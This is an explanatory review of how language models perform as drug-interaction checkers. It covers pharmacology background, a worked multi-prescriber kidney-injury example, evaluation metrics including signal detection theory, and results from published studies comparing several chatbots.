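# How well language models detect drug–drug and drug–condition conflicts

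## How drug conflicts arise between specialties, and how detection is scored

A drug–drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or blood level of another. A drug–condition conflict occurs when a disease or other condition, such as pregnancy, makes a drug dangerous. Both are mainly a problem for people who take many medicines, who tend to have several doctors. Each doctor may choose the right drug for the disease they treat, but the combination may still harm the patient. Pharmacists look for these conflicts by hand, and many hospitals and pharmacies also use software to find them automatically. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

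*Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization, pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients and found preventable harm from medicines in 5% of patients. About a quarter of that harm was severe or life-threatening, and 53% arose at the point of prescribing. The 5% includes harm from every kind of medication error, such as wrong doses and poor monitoring. Interactions account for a small part of it, with *Performance Assessment of Software to Detect and Assist Prescribers* (Morte-Romea, Luque-Gómez and colleagues, 2020) citing an estimate of 3 to 5% of preventable adverse drug events. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one patient in 500, but they come from different populations and the result is little better than a guess.

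### Two kinds of interaction

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of another reaches the blood or how long it stays there. This often happens through the cytochrome P450 (CYP) enzymes, which sit mostly in the liver and break down many drugs. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, classifies drugs as substrates, inhibitors or inducers of these enzymes. A substrate is broken down by the enzyme. An inhibitor hinders the enzyme, so the substrate builds up. An inducer makes the body produce more of the enzyme, so the substrate disappears faster. The FDA measures the effect by the change in exposure, which is the area under the curve of the substrate's blood concentration over time. A strong inhibitor raises exposure to a sensitive substrate at least fivefold, a moderate one two- to fivefold, and a weak one 1.25- to twofold. A strong inducer cuts exposure by 80% or more.

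Clarithromycin, an antibiotic for infections such as chest infections, is a strong inhibitor of the enzyme group CYP3A. Simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that the same patient may have taken for years, is a sensitive substrate of CYP3A. By the FDA's definitions, a course of clarithromycin can therefore make one simvastatin tablet act like five. Simvastatin levels have especially large room to rise because the gut wall and liver normally let less than 5% of each dose reach the circulation, according to *Using Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Models for Assessing Pharmacokinetic Drug–Drug Interactions* (2025). The excess can damage muscle and, in the worst case, cause a massive breakdown of muscle tissue. Other interactions weaken a drug. Rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug, speeds up the enzyme that clears apixaban, which prevents blood clots, so the patient loses protection.

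In a pharmacodynamic interaction, drugs act on the same organ or process, and their effects add up or oppose each other without changing the drugs' blood levels. The review *Molecular Aspects of Geriatric Pharmacotherapy* (2025) cites opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), which both depress the brain and together can suppress breathing. It also describes a slower accumulation of effects in older patients. An antidepressant, a bladder drug and an antihistamine may each block the messenger acetylcholine a little. None looks alarming alone, but together they can cause confusion. Effects can oppose each other when a patient takes a beta-blocker for the heart and uses a salbutamol inhaler for asthma, because the beta-blocker can occupy the receptors that the inhaler has to stimulate.

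The FDA's list covers enzymes and the proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes. It leaves out pharmacodynamic interactions, so a reader who relied on it alone would miss the conflict between the opioid and the sedative.

### Drug–condition conflicts

A single drug can conflict with a patient's condition. Thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs, make the body retain fluid, which can worsen heart failure. A conflict is called a contraindication when the drug must not be given at all. Drug database publishers try to reserve that term for clear cases. In Wolters Kluwer's *Using the Interactions Module*, the top grade for a drug–disease pair applies when the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit", and a lower grade covers pairs for which the source documents merely advise against use.

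Beta-blockers carry some risk for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, but the benefit is greater for most of those who also have coronary heart disease. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, therefore did not count that pair when they searched UK national guidelines for conflicts. They checked the drugs recommended in the guidelines for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and depression against 11 other common conditions. Serious drug–condition conflicts were rare except with chronic kidney disease, which accounted for 27 of the 32 conflicts among diabetes drugs and all 16 in the other two guidelines. The standard UK drug reference called for changing the dose in 14 of those 27 conflicts and avoiding the drug in the other 13.

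### Three prescribers and one pair of kidneys

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman has heart failure and a worn-out knee. Her cardiologist prescribes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, which relaxes blood vessels and eases the heart's work. Her family doctor adds furosemide, a diuretic, to drain the fluid from her swollen ankles. Some months later, an orthopaedic surgeon gives her naproxen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) like ibuprofen, for her knee.

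The kidneys filter blood through tiny knots of capillaries, each with a small artery leading in and another leading out. Filtering depends on the pressure inside the knots. When blood supply drops, a healthy kidney can maintain that pressure in two ways: prostaglandins, which are local chemical messengers, widen the artery leading in, and the hormone angiotensin II narrows the artery leading out. Furosemide reduces the volume of blood. Naproxen stops the production of prostaglandins, so the artery leading in narrows, and ramipril stops the production of angiotensin II, so the artery leading out widens. Together, these effects lower the pressure. If it falls far enough, the kidneys suddenly stop filtering properly, which is called acute kidney injury. The injury can then create new drug–condition conflicts, because the kidneys also clear many of the patient's other medicines.

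Doctors call this trio the "triple whammy", a name that *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Thomas. The mechanism is simple, but there is less certainty about how dangerous the combination is and which part of it causes the harm.

Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers*, followed 487,372 British patients on blood pressure drugs for an average of almost six years. Angiotensin receptor blockers act on the same hormone as ACE inhibitors, and most studies treat the two together. The researchers compared the 2,215 patients admitted to hospital with acute kidney injury with similar patients who were not. Adding an NSAID to a diuretic taken with an ACE inhibitor or receptor blocker was associated with a rate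 of kidney injury 1.31 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.53), but adding one to any of these drugs alone was not associated with more kidney injury. For the three-drug combination, the ratio was 1.82 in the first 30 days, and the excess had gone after 90 days. The study left out anyone with known kidney disease, so it probably understates the risk for the frailest patients.

Two Japanese studies by an overlapping team had somewhat different results. Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues (2025), in *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, studied 41,904 people who already took the other two drugs and then received an NSAID. Their rate of kidney injury was 20.0 per 1,000 person-years, about double the 9.6 in people who took the two drugs without an NSAID. But only 54 people were injured, roughly one in 800, over a typical follow-up of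 a week. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, then compared 92,880 patients with themselves at different times. Kidney injury was about as common in periods on all three drugs as in periods on only the diuretic and the NSAID (ratio 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.19), which suggests that the ACE inhibitor adds little risk. This kind of comparison removes fixed differences between people, but it does not fully remove changes in how ill a person is from month to month, and doctors tend to prescribe more diuretic just when a patient is getting worse.

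In Lapi and colleagues' data the danger lies in the three-drug combination, while in the 2026 data it lies in one pair. The difference hardly matters to the patient's doctors, since the diuretic and the painkiller came from different people either way, but it matters a good deal for software. If the harm comes from all three drugs together, a tool that checks drugs two at a time can pass all three pairs as tolerable and never check the full combination.

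In earlier work by the Japanese team, 65% of triple whammy cases began when an NSAID was added to the other two drugs, and injury followed a median of 6.5 days after the NSAID started. The last prescriber triggered the injury in these cases, and was probably the one thinking least about the patient's heart.

### Why each order passes review in its own field

A second cardiologist reviewing the ramipril would approve it, because ACE inhibitors are a first-line treatment for nearly everyone with heart failure. The family doctor's furosemide would also pass review, since doctors routinely combine diuretics with ACE inhibitors in heart failure. NSAIDs are an ordinary choice for the patient's osteoarthritis pain, and her last kidney test was normal. The surgeon's reviewer would therefore approve the naproxen if he considered only whether it suits a painful knee.

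Guidelines do little to correct this, because their writers mostly consider one disease at a time. Dumbreck and colleagues also checked the drugs in their three guidelines against the drugs that 12 guidelines recommend for common chronic conditions. They found 133 potentially serious drug–drug interactions for the diabetes guideline, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of them. The depression guideline warned only about bleeding when patients combine certain antidepressants with NSAIDs or aspirin, and the heart failure guideline explicitly discussed none. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be if it happened, not how often it does. The counts would have been higher if they had included drugs for short-term illnesses, such as antibiotics.

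A guideline that listed every one of these pairs would be unreadable, and Dumbreck and colleagues conclude that paper guidelines can only ever cover a minority of them. Clinicians also can't rely on memory. In one test that Morte-Romea and colleagues cite, clinicians recognised 44% of the interacting pairs they saw.

### Counting the checks

A patient's regimen is all the drugs they are taking at a given time. Following treatment guidelines can easily lead to a long regimen. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* describes an exercise in which Boyd and colleagues applied standard guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic diseases. The resulting regimen had 12 drugs, taken in 19 doses a day.

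A regimen of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each drug can be paired with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten drugs give 45 pairs. The number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which is 120 for ten drugs. If the patient has five conditions, checking each drug against each condition adds 50 drug–condition pairs. An eleventh drug would add 10 drug pairs, 45 triples and 5 drug–condition pairs.

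Most of these combinations are harmless, but few of them fall within one doctor's field, so specialists who check only their own orders miss most of them. Suppose three specialists prescribed the ten drugs, one of them four drugs and the others three each. Their separate checks would cover 6, 3 and 3 pairs, or 12 of the 45. The other 33 pairs combine drugs from different specialists, and 114 of the 120 triples include drugs from at least two specialists.

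Reference works list pairs because of the same arithmetic. A catalogue of 2,000 drugs contains about two million pairs, which are mostly manageable by class ("any NSAID with any diuretic"). It also contains about 1.3 billion triples, and researchers have studied only a small fraction of them.

### How an interaction checker works

An interaction checker is conventional software that looks up drug pairs in a curated database and shows graded warnings. One of the best known is Lexidrug, which many studies still call by its older name, Lexicomp. According to its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, the user enters the patient's drugs, including over-the-counter and herbal products, along with any drug allergies. The program then lists the interactions it has on file, each graded with a letter. By default, it also flags two drugs from the same class as duplicates.

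| Letter | Action | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | The data show no interaction between the two drugs |
| B | No action needed | The drugs may interact, but there is little or no evidence of clinical concern |
| C | Monitor therapy | The interaction can matter; benefits usually outweigh risks, with a plan to watch for ill effects |
| D | Consider therapy modification | A clinician must weigh benefit and risk for this patient and act, for instance by changing a dose or a drug |
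| X | Avoid combination | Risks usually outweigh benefits |

An X is slightly weaker than a strict contraindication, since "usually" leaves room for exceptions. Each letter comes with a longer entry that gives management advice and references to the literature. Some entries begin with "dependencies", Wolters Kluwer's term for facts about the patient or the prescription that make the interaction worse or rule it out, such as poor kidney function, a gene variant or how the drug is given. The clinician has to decide whether they apply.

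Studies of language models often reduce the five letters to two groups. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025), for example, treats D and X as "action required" and A, B and C as no action. This is sensible for a busy clinic, but it makes scores depend heavily on whether the reference grades a pair C or D. If it grades the diuretic and the painkiller C, a model that gives no warning about them is marked correct. Checkers also differ in which interactions they list. The six that Morte-Romea and colleagues tested found between 40% and 100% of the same ten interactions.

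### Sensitivity, specificity and the other measures

To score a model, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, which may be a database like Lexidrug or expert judgement. In a hypothetical example, a model reviews 1,000 drug pairs, 100 of which are real conflicts according to the reference standard.

| | Real conflict | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 180 | 270 |
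| No warning | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real conflicts that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other ten are missed interactions. Specificity is the share of harmless pairs that the model leaves unflagged, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The other 180 are false alarms. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of warnings that are correct, here 90 of 270, or 33%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged pairs that are harmless, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

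With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, this model would give a doctor two false alarms for every correct warning, because harmless pairs are much more common than dangerous ones. If the test had contained 500 of each, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced 450 correct warnings and 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of 82%. A predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of real conflicts in the test. Some tests cannot measure false alarms. The ten pairs in Morte-Romea and colleagues' comparison were all real interactions, so a program that flagged every pair would have found all ten.

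Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, has a similar weakness. The model above gets 810 of 1,000 right, or 81%. A program that never gave a warning would get 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement with the reference standard exceeds what chance would produce. The model flags 27% of pairs and the reference standard 10%, so by chance both would flag 0.27 × 0.10 = 2.7% of pairs and both would pass 0.73 × 0.90 = 65.7%. Expected agreement is 68.4%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the most it could have been:

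κ = (0.81 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score the program that never warns would get. When the answers are severity letters, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. With quadratic weights, confusing A with X (four steps apart) counts 16 times as much as confusing C with D. Some papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here 0.49), which does not include the 720 harmless pairs that the model correctly passed.

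All of these measures depend on what counts as one answer. In the oral surgery study, models gave a single letter for each simulated patient, however many drugs the patient took, so a model could choose the right letter after identifying the wrong pair. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025)scored three things separately: whether the model flagged any problem in a patient who had one, whether it identified the right problems, and whether it proposed a suitable remedy. A model that warned the woman with the bad knee about her cholesterol tablets but overlooked her kidneys would pass the first test and fail the second.

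## Finding interactions that are already listed

The simplest way to test a language model as an interaction checker is to name some drugs and ask which of them interact. The answers are already in databases such as Lexidrug, so in a closed-book test, without documents or tools, the model only has to recall what it learned in training. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, point out that conventional checkers do this perfectly for every pair in their own database. A chatbot can at best match them on this task. The test is still useful because patients without a checker may ask a chatbot, and because a model that can't recall listed interactions is unlikely to manage harder tasks.

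### The chatbots of 2023

In *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions* (2023), Juhi, Pipil and colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT "can I take X and Y together?" for each of 40 drug pairs. Two pharmacologists judged 39 of the answers correct, although 20 of those did not establish why the drugs interact. All 40 pairs were real interactions, so the test could not measure false alarms.

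Al-Ashwal, Zawiah and colleagues (2023) included harmless pairs in *Evaluating the Sensitivity, Specificity, and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI*. They paired five drugs with 51 of the most commonly prescribed ones and asked four chatbots to grade each of the 255 pairs from "no known interaction" to "contraindicated". With the free database Drugs.com as the reference, the two ChatGPT versions detected 75% to 82% of the significant interactions, but ChatGPT-3.5 had a specificity of only 39%. Microsoft's Bing AI reached 89% on both specificity and overall accuracy, but it could search the web and often cited Drugs.com, so its score reflects lookup more than recall.

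Two of the five drugs were the closely related antibiotics clarithromycin and azithromycin. Clarithromycin, a strong CYP3A inhibitor, interacts with many more drugs than azithromycin does. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly classified 66% of the harmless azithromycin pairs as harmless, but only 4% of the harmless clarithromycin pairs, which is consistent with one pair out of 25. It apparently associated clarithromycin with interactions in general and warned about it almost regardless of the other drug.

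Google's Bard erred in the other direction. Sulaiman, Shaba and colleagues (2023), in *Screening the Drug-Drug Interactions Between Antimicrobials and Other Prescribed Medications*, ran 414 prescriptions from Iraqi pharmacies through Bard and Lexicomp. Bard reported 68 interactions and Lexicomp 90, but their grades for individual prescriptions agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa 0.01). Lexicomp graded 11 prescriptions D. Bard gave no Ds and only two Xs, the one grade above D, so it must have graded at least nine of the 11 too low.

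### GPT-5 and its contemporaries

OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better in an anaesthesia test from October 2025. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 40 short cases, each giving a patient's age, an operation and usually two or three drugs. An AI tool called OpenEvidence wrote the cases and an anaesthesiologist checked them. The reference standard was Lexicomp, and interactions graded C, D or X counted as significant. An answer was correct only if it covered every listed interaction and gave suitable advice. The free version of GPT-5 answered 39 cases correctly in one run and 37 in another, a total of 76 out of 80 (95%).

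One case failed only in the first run, and three failed only in the second. GPT-5 could evidently produce the missing information in all four cases, and a doctor who asked twice would have seen it. But like Juhi and colleagues, the researchers included no harmless combinations, and their prompt asked for "clinically relevant drug interactions or perioperative concerns", which encourages a long list.

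Kudaş (2026), in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, compared GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude on the drugs that stop a patient's body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. Two transplant pharmacists and a transplant physician scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Full marks required an answer that was correct and specific enough to act on. On the questions about major interactions, the models achieved this as follows:

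| Model | Full marks on interaction questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35 of 37 (95%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Claude | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 37 (84%) |

With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the lost marks came from answers that were safe but vague, such as advice to monitor drug levels without saying whether they would rise or fall. A few answers had the direction wrong, which can be worse than giving no warning. Tacrolimus, the main anti-rejection drug, builds up when a patient also takes certain antifungals, because they inhibit the enzyme that clears it. A doctor who read that tacrolimus levels would fall might raise the dose.

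All four models in this study supposedly received the same 150 questions, but the totals by topic add up to 148 for two of them and 152 for the other two. The paper's list of limitations also describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated" models, which leaves some doubt about what Kudaş queried.

These results suggest that models miss well-known interactions much less often than they did in 2023, although the studies used different drugs and standards. There is less evidence on false alarms, and it is less encouraging. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* found that high sensitivity often came with low specificity.

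### Five models on the same 500 cases

*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons*, the oral-surgery study above, measured both kinds of error using 500 simulated patients who had just had a wisdom tooth removed. Each received a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short course of a steroid, in addition to any drugs they already took for long-term illnesses. Three experienced surgeons graded every case from A to X, consulting reference works when needed, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Each of the five models graded the same cases under the same instructions.

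The published percentages imply that 50 of the 500 cases needed action (rated D or X), so the percentages can be converted back into counts. The false-alarm counts for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner are approximate because the study rounded their specificity.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found, of 50 | False alarms, of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% | 9 | 0 |
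| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% | 44 | about 202 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94% | about 56% | 47 | about 198 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 98% | 56.7% | 49 | 195 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 42% | 50 | 261 |

DeepSeek-Chat had the highest accuracy, at 91.8%, but a program that never warned would have scored 90%. DeepSeek-Chat missed 41 of the 50 cases where the surgeons saw a need to act. ChatGPT-5 missed one, but it also warned in 195 cases where they did not, so about four in five of its warnings were false.

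DeepSeek-Chat may know more about drug interactions than it appears to, because a model that knew very little would probably have raised some false alarms, and DeepSeek-Chat raised none.

### How a threshold could produce both results

Whether a model warns about a combination depends on how dangerous it rates the combination and on its threshold for warning. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, including that ibuprofen moderately raises the risk of bleeding in someone taking the antidepressant sertraline. One may grade this C, "monitor", and the other D, "consider changing the treatment". The first model has missed an interaction if the surgeons chose D, and the second has raised a false alarm if they chose C.

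The letter grades in the oral-surgery study fit this explanation well. ChatGPT-5 was more than one letter away from the surgeons' grade in only nine cases (1.8%), so at least 186 of its 195 false alarms were cases that the surgeons graded C and it graded D. Each model was off by more than one letter in at most 23 cases, so at least 18 of DeepSeek-Chat's 41 misses were D cases that it graded C, which means it had not treated those combinations as harmless. The surgeons also chose the more serious grade when their reference works disagreed, which would have turned some C cases into Ds and so into misses for DeepSeek-Chat.

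Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two influences. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) give the standard formulas in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. H is the model's sensitivity, and F is its false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.98) = 2.05.

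d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how well the model separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0. The threshold, c, is positive for a model that is reluctant to warn and negative for one that warns readily. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. For ChatGPT-5, H is then 49.5/51 = 0.971 and F is 195.5/451 = 0.433. This gives d′ = 1.89 + 0.17 = 2.06 and c = −½ (1.89 − 0.17) = −0.86. The same calculation for all five models gives:

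| Model | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.1 | −1.3 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.3 | −0.5 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-5 were about equally good at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones and differed almost entirely in their thresholds for flagging a case. DeepSeek-Reasoner, however, was worse than ChatGPT-5, finding fewer dangerous cases and raising slightly more false alarms.

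The d′ for DeepSeek-Chat is uncertain because it is based on zero false alarms in 450 cases. If the model's true false-alarm rate were 0.8%, about the highest consistent with that count, its d′ would be nearer 1.5. The formulas also assume that apparent danger varies as much among harmless cases as among dangerous ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested the equivalent assumption on factual questions and found that it failed for every model examined, which makes comparisons between models with very different thresholds less reliable.

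The study's area under the curve (AUC) figures suggest that ChatGPT-5 was somewhat better than DeepSeek-Chat at distinguishing cases that needed action from those that did not. The AUC is the probability that a case needing action gets a higher letter than one that does not, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.776 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.698 for DeepSeek-Chat, though the measure is coarse because there are only five letters and many cases tie. The difference in threshold probably accounts for most of the 80-point gap in sensitivity, and the difference in ability for some of the rest.

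Studies outside medicine also find that thresholds vary independently of ability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding when to use a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it most of the time. The researchers could also move the threshold by adjusting a model's internal activity. This raised one Mistral model's tool use from 37% of examples to 55%, while its accuracy changed by only three percentage points.

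Wording can also move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how often they refused safe and unsafe requests. The instructions affected the models' readiness to refuse much more than their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, and all 13 refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. Refusing a harmful request is a different task from warning about a drug, but the drug studies may show the same effect. ChatGPT-3.5 had a specificity of 39% on Al-Ashwal and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but in a study of hospital patients cited by Lee and colleagues, its specificity was above 95% and its sensitivity at most 16%. The patients and the reference standard also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the gap.

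### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is adjustable, the right setting depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the oral-surgery cases, replacing DeepSeek-Chat with ChatGPT-5 would catch 40 more dangerous combinations but add 195 false alarms, or about five for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a missed interaction is more than five times as bad as a needless warning, which is surely true for serious bleeding. Switching from ChatGPT-5 to Gemini-2.5-Pro would catch one more case and add 66 false alarms, which is much harder to justify.

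The number of false alarms for each extra case detected also rises when dangerous combinations are rarer. In this study, one case in ten needed action. If it were one in 100, switching from DeepSeek-Chat to ChatGPT-5 would add about 54 false alarms for each extra case detected. A hospital therefore can't copy a threshold from a published study without knowing how common serious interactions are among its own patients.

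Researchers can state the threshold in the prompt. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) asked for only D and X interactions in their intensive-care study, *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*. The oral-surgery prompt defined D and X as grades that require action but left each model to decide which interactions require it.

### A test that would separate threshold from ignorance

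Researchers could settle the question by asking each model for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a letter. They could then set a separate cut-off for each model, so that all of them raise false alarms in, say, 10% of harmless cases, and compare how many dangerous cases each one finds. DeepSeek-Chat's problem was the threshold if it then found as many as ChatGPT-5, but if it still missed most of them, it lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

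Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ColdDDI*, gave models pairs of drugs from the database DrugBank, with a few facts about each drug, and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". Eleven small open models, used without extra training, had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance level. They tended to give the same answer for every pair, and a different cut-off would not have helped because their scores barely separated interacting pairs from the others. GPT-4o reached 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75. These scores may slightly understate the models' ability, because the "harmless" pairs were simply absent from DrugBank and some may really interact. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which includes 750 interacting and non-interacting pairs, similarly found that general-purpose Qwen models largely failed without extra training, while MedGemma, a model trained on medical material,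 did not.

Another option is to remove the threshold by making the model choose which of two regimens is more dangerous, so that being cautious or bold no longer helps. Blotske and colleagues did something close to this with three older models, GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time when they had to pick which of two drugs interacted with a third. They were right only 50% to 61% of the time when they had to say whether a proposed severity letter for a pair was correct, a task where guessing would have scored 50%. The second task needs finer knowledge, so the threshold does not explain the whole gap, but a model can evidently recognise an interaction without being able to grade its severity.

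Nobody seems to have run either test on the two models from the oral-surgery study. Simply asking DeepSeek-Chat about the 41 cases it missed would be less informative, because the question suggests that something is wrong.

### Which interactions models miss

Moderate interactions are the easiest to miss. In the longer drug lists that Blotske and colleagues used, the three models found 58% to 74% of the C pairs and 72% to 85% of the D and X pairs. This is partly reassuring, since C pairs call for monitoring and not a change of treatment. But the models also missed some dangerous pairs, including:

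- enoxaparin with alteplase, which can cause severe bleeding
- trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, with spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels
- dronedarone with azithromycin, which can disturb the heart's rhythm
- phenytoin with apixaban, which weakens the protection against blood clots

Three of these combine a drug for the heart or circulation with one for an infection or epilepsy, so the two drugs could easily come from different prescribers.

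Models also tend to leave out an interaction when they have found another. In Lee and colleagues' study, all four failed answers named at least one major interaction. For a patient on warfarin, citalopram and propofol, GPT-5 left out propofol's possible effect on heart rhythm. For a patient on fluoxetine and methadone, it didn't mention that fluoxetine changes how the body breaks down methadone. An incomplete answer may be more misleading than no warning, because a reader who sees one sensible warning has no reason to look for another.

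Rare interactions are harder to assess because most tests use common drugs. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites earlier work in which models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training. Tests built from the most prescribed drugs will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model detects interactions.

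Models also miss far more interactions when they have to look for every kind of problem at once. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition and asked them to list everything wrong with each. Of the 270 problems, 33 were interactions. Qwen found 73% of the interactions, Kimi 61%, DeepSeek 39%, and Doubao and ChatGPT 30% each, even though all five could search the internet. The ChatGPT model was GPT-4o-mini, which was small and already old. Scoring was also strict, since an answer counted only if it gave the correct reason. Even so, these results are far below the 95% that GPT-5 achieved when asked about interactions.

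### Whether longer lists hide more

Accuracy appears to fall as the list of drugs grows. In Blotske and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time with three drugs and 71% of the time when it had to find the one interacting pair among four to six.

The decline mostly disappears after a correction for guessing. With three drugs the model chose between two answers, so a blind guess was right half the time. Most of the longer lists had four drugs and therefore six pairs, so a guess was right about one time in six. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. The share it knows is then (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance):

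| Model | Accuracy, 3 drugs | Accuracy, 4–6 drugs | Share known, 3 drugs | Share known, 4–6 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 71% | 73% | 66% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85% | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 82% | 69% | 63% | 62% |

After this crude correction, GPT-4o-mini still drops a little, LLaMA3-70B stays level and MedGemma-27B improves, so these data are weak evidence for an effect of list length. Six drugs is also a short list for an older patient with several diseases. Normand and colleagues found that performance declined with complexity in NHS records, but complex patients differ from simple ones in more than the number of drugs they take. A cleaner experiment would hide one interacting pair among two, six and then 14 harmless drugs and ask the same question each time.

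Longer drug lists are riskier even if a model's accuracy doesn't fall as they grow, because they tend to contain more interactions. If a model finds each interaction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all of them in only 77% of patients who have five. False alarms also add up. If nearly all the 45 pairs in a ten-drug regimen are harmless, a specificity of 95% per pair produces an average of about two false alarms per patient.

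### The models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on listed interactions. The nearest is *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, July 2026), which compared ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 questions about drugs in oral surgery. Only some of the questions were about interactions. Two surgeons rated the answers on five-point scales, which gives some indication of their quality but not a rate of missed interactions or false alarms.

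The current models very likely recall more interactions than GPT-5, which missed few of the common ones. Their false-alarm rates are much harder to guess, because a new release can raise or lower the threshold for flagging an interaction. Dong and colleagues tested two same-size releases of one Mistral model, published months apart, and found that one tended not to act while the other acted too readily.

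## Working out an interaction from how the drugs act

An interaction checker can only flag pairs listed in its database. A language model could in principle work out an unlisted interaction by recalling that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the same enzyme clears drug B, then combining the two facts.

### One pair, step by step

Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026), in *MARD*, use the example of voriconazole, an antifungal, and axitinib, a cancer drug. A cancer patient with a fungal infection could easily get them from two different specialists. The inference runs as follows:

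1. Voriconazole inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4.
2. CYP3A4 breaks down axitinib.
3. The patient therefore clears axitinib more slowly, and its level in the blood rises.
4. The higher level makes axitinib's side effects, such as high blood pressure, more likely.

A model may simply remember this pair, but the same steps would work for one that no database lists.

Any of the steps can fail. For example, a model may get a fact wrong. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Large Language Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o was asked whether the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down a particular molecule. It answered incorrectly, on the grounds that nitrogen-containing compounds generally suit this family of enzymes. The paper uses this example to promote a rival model, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

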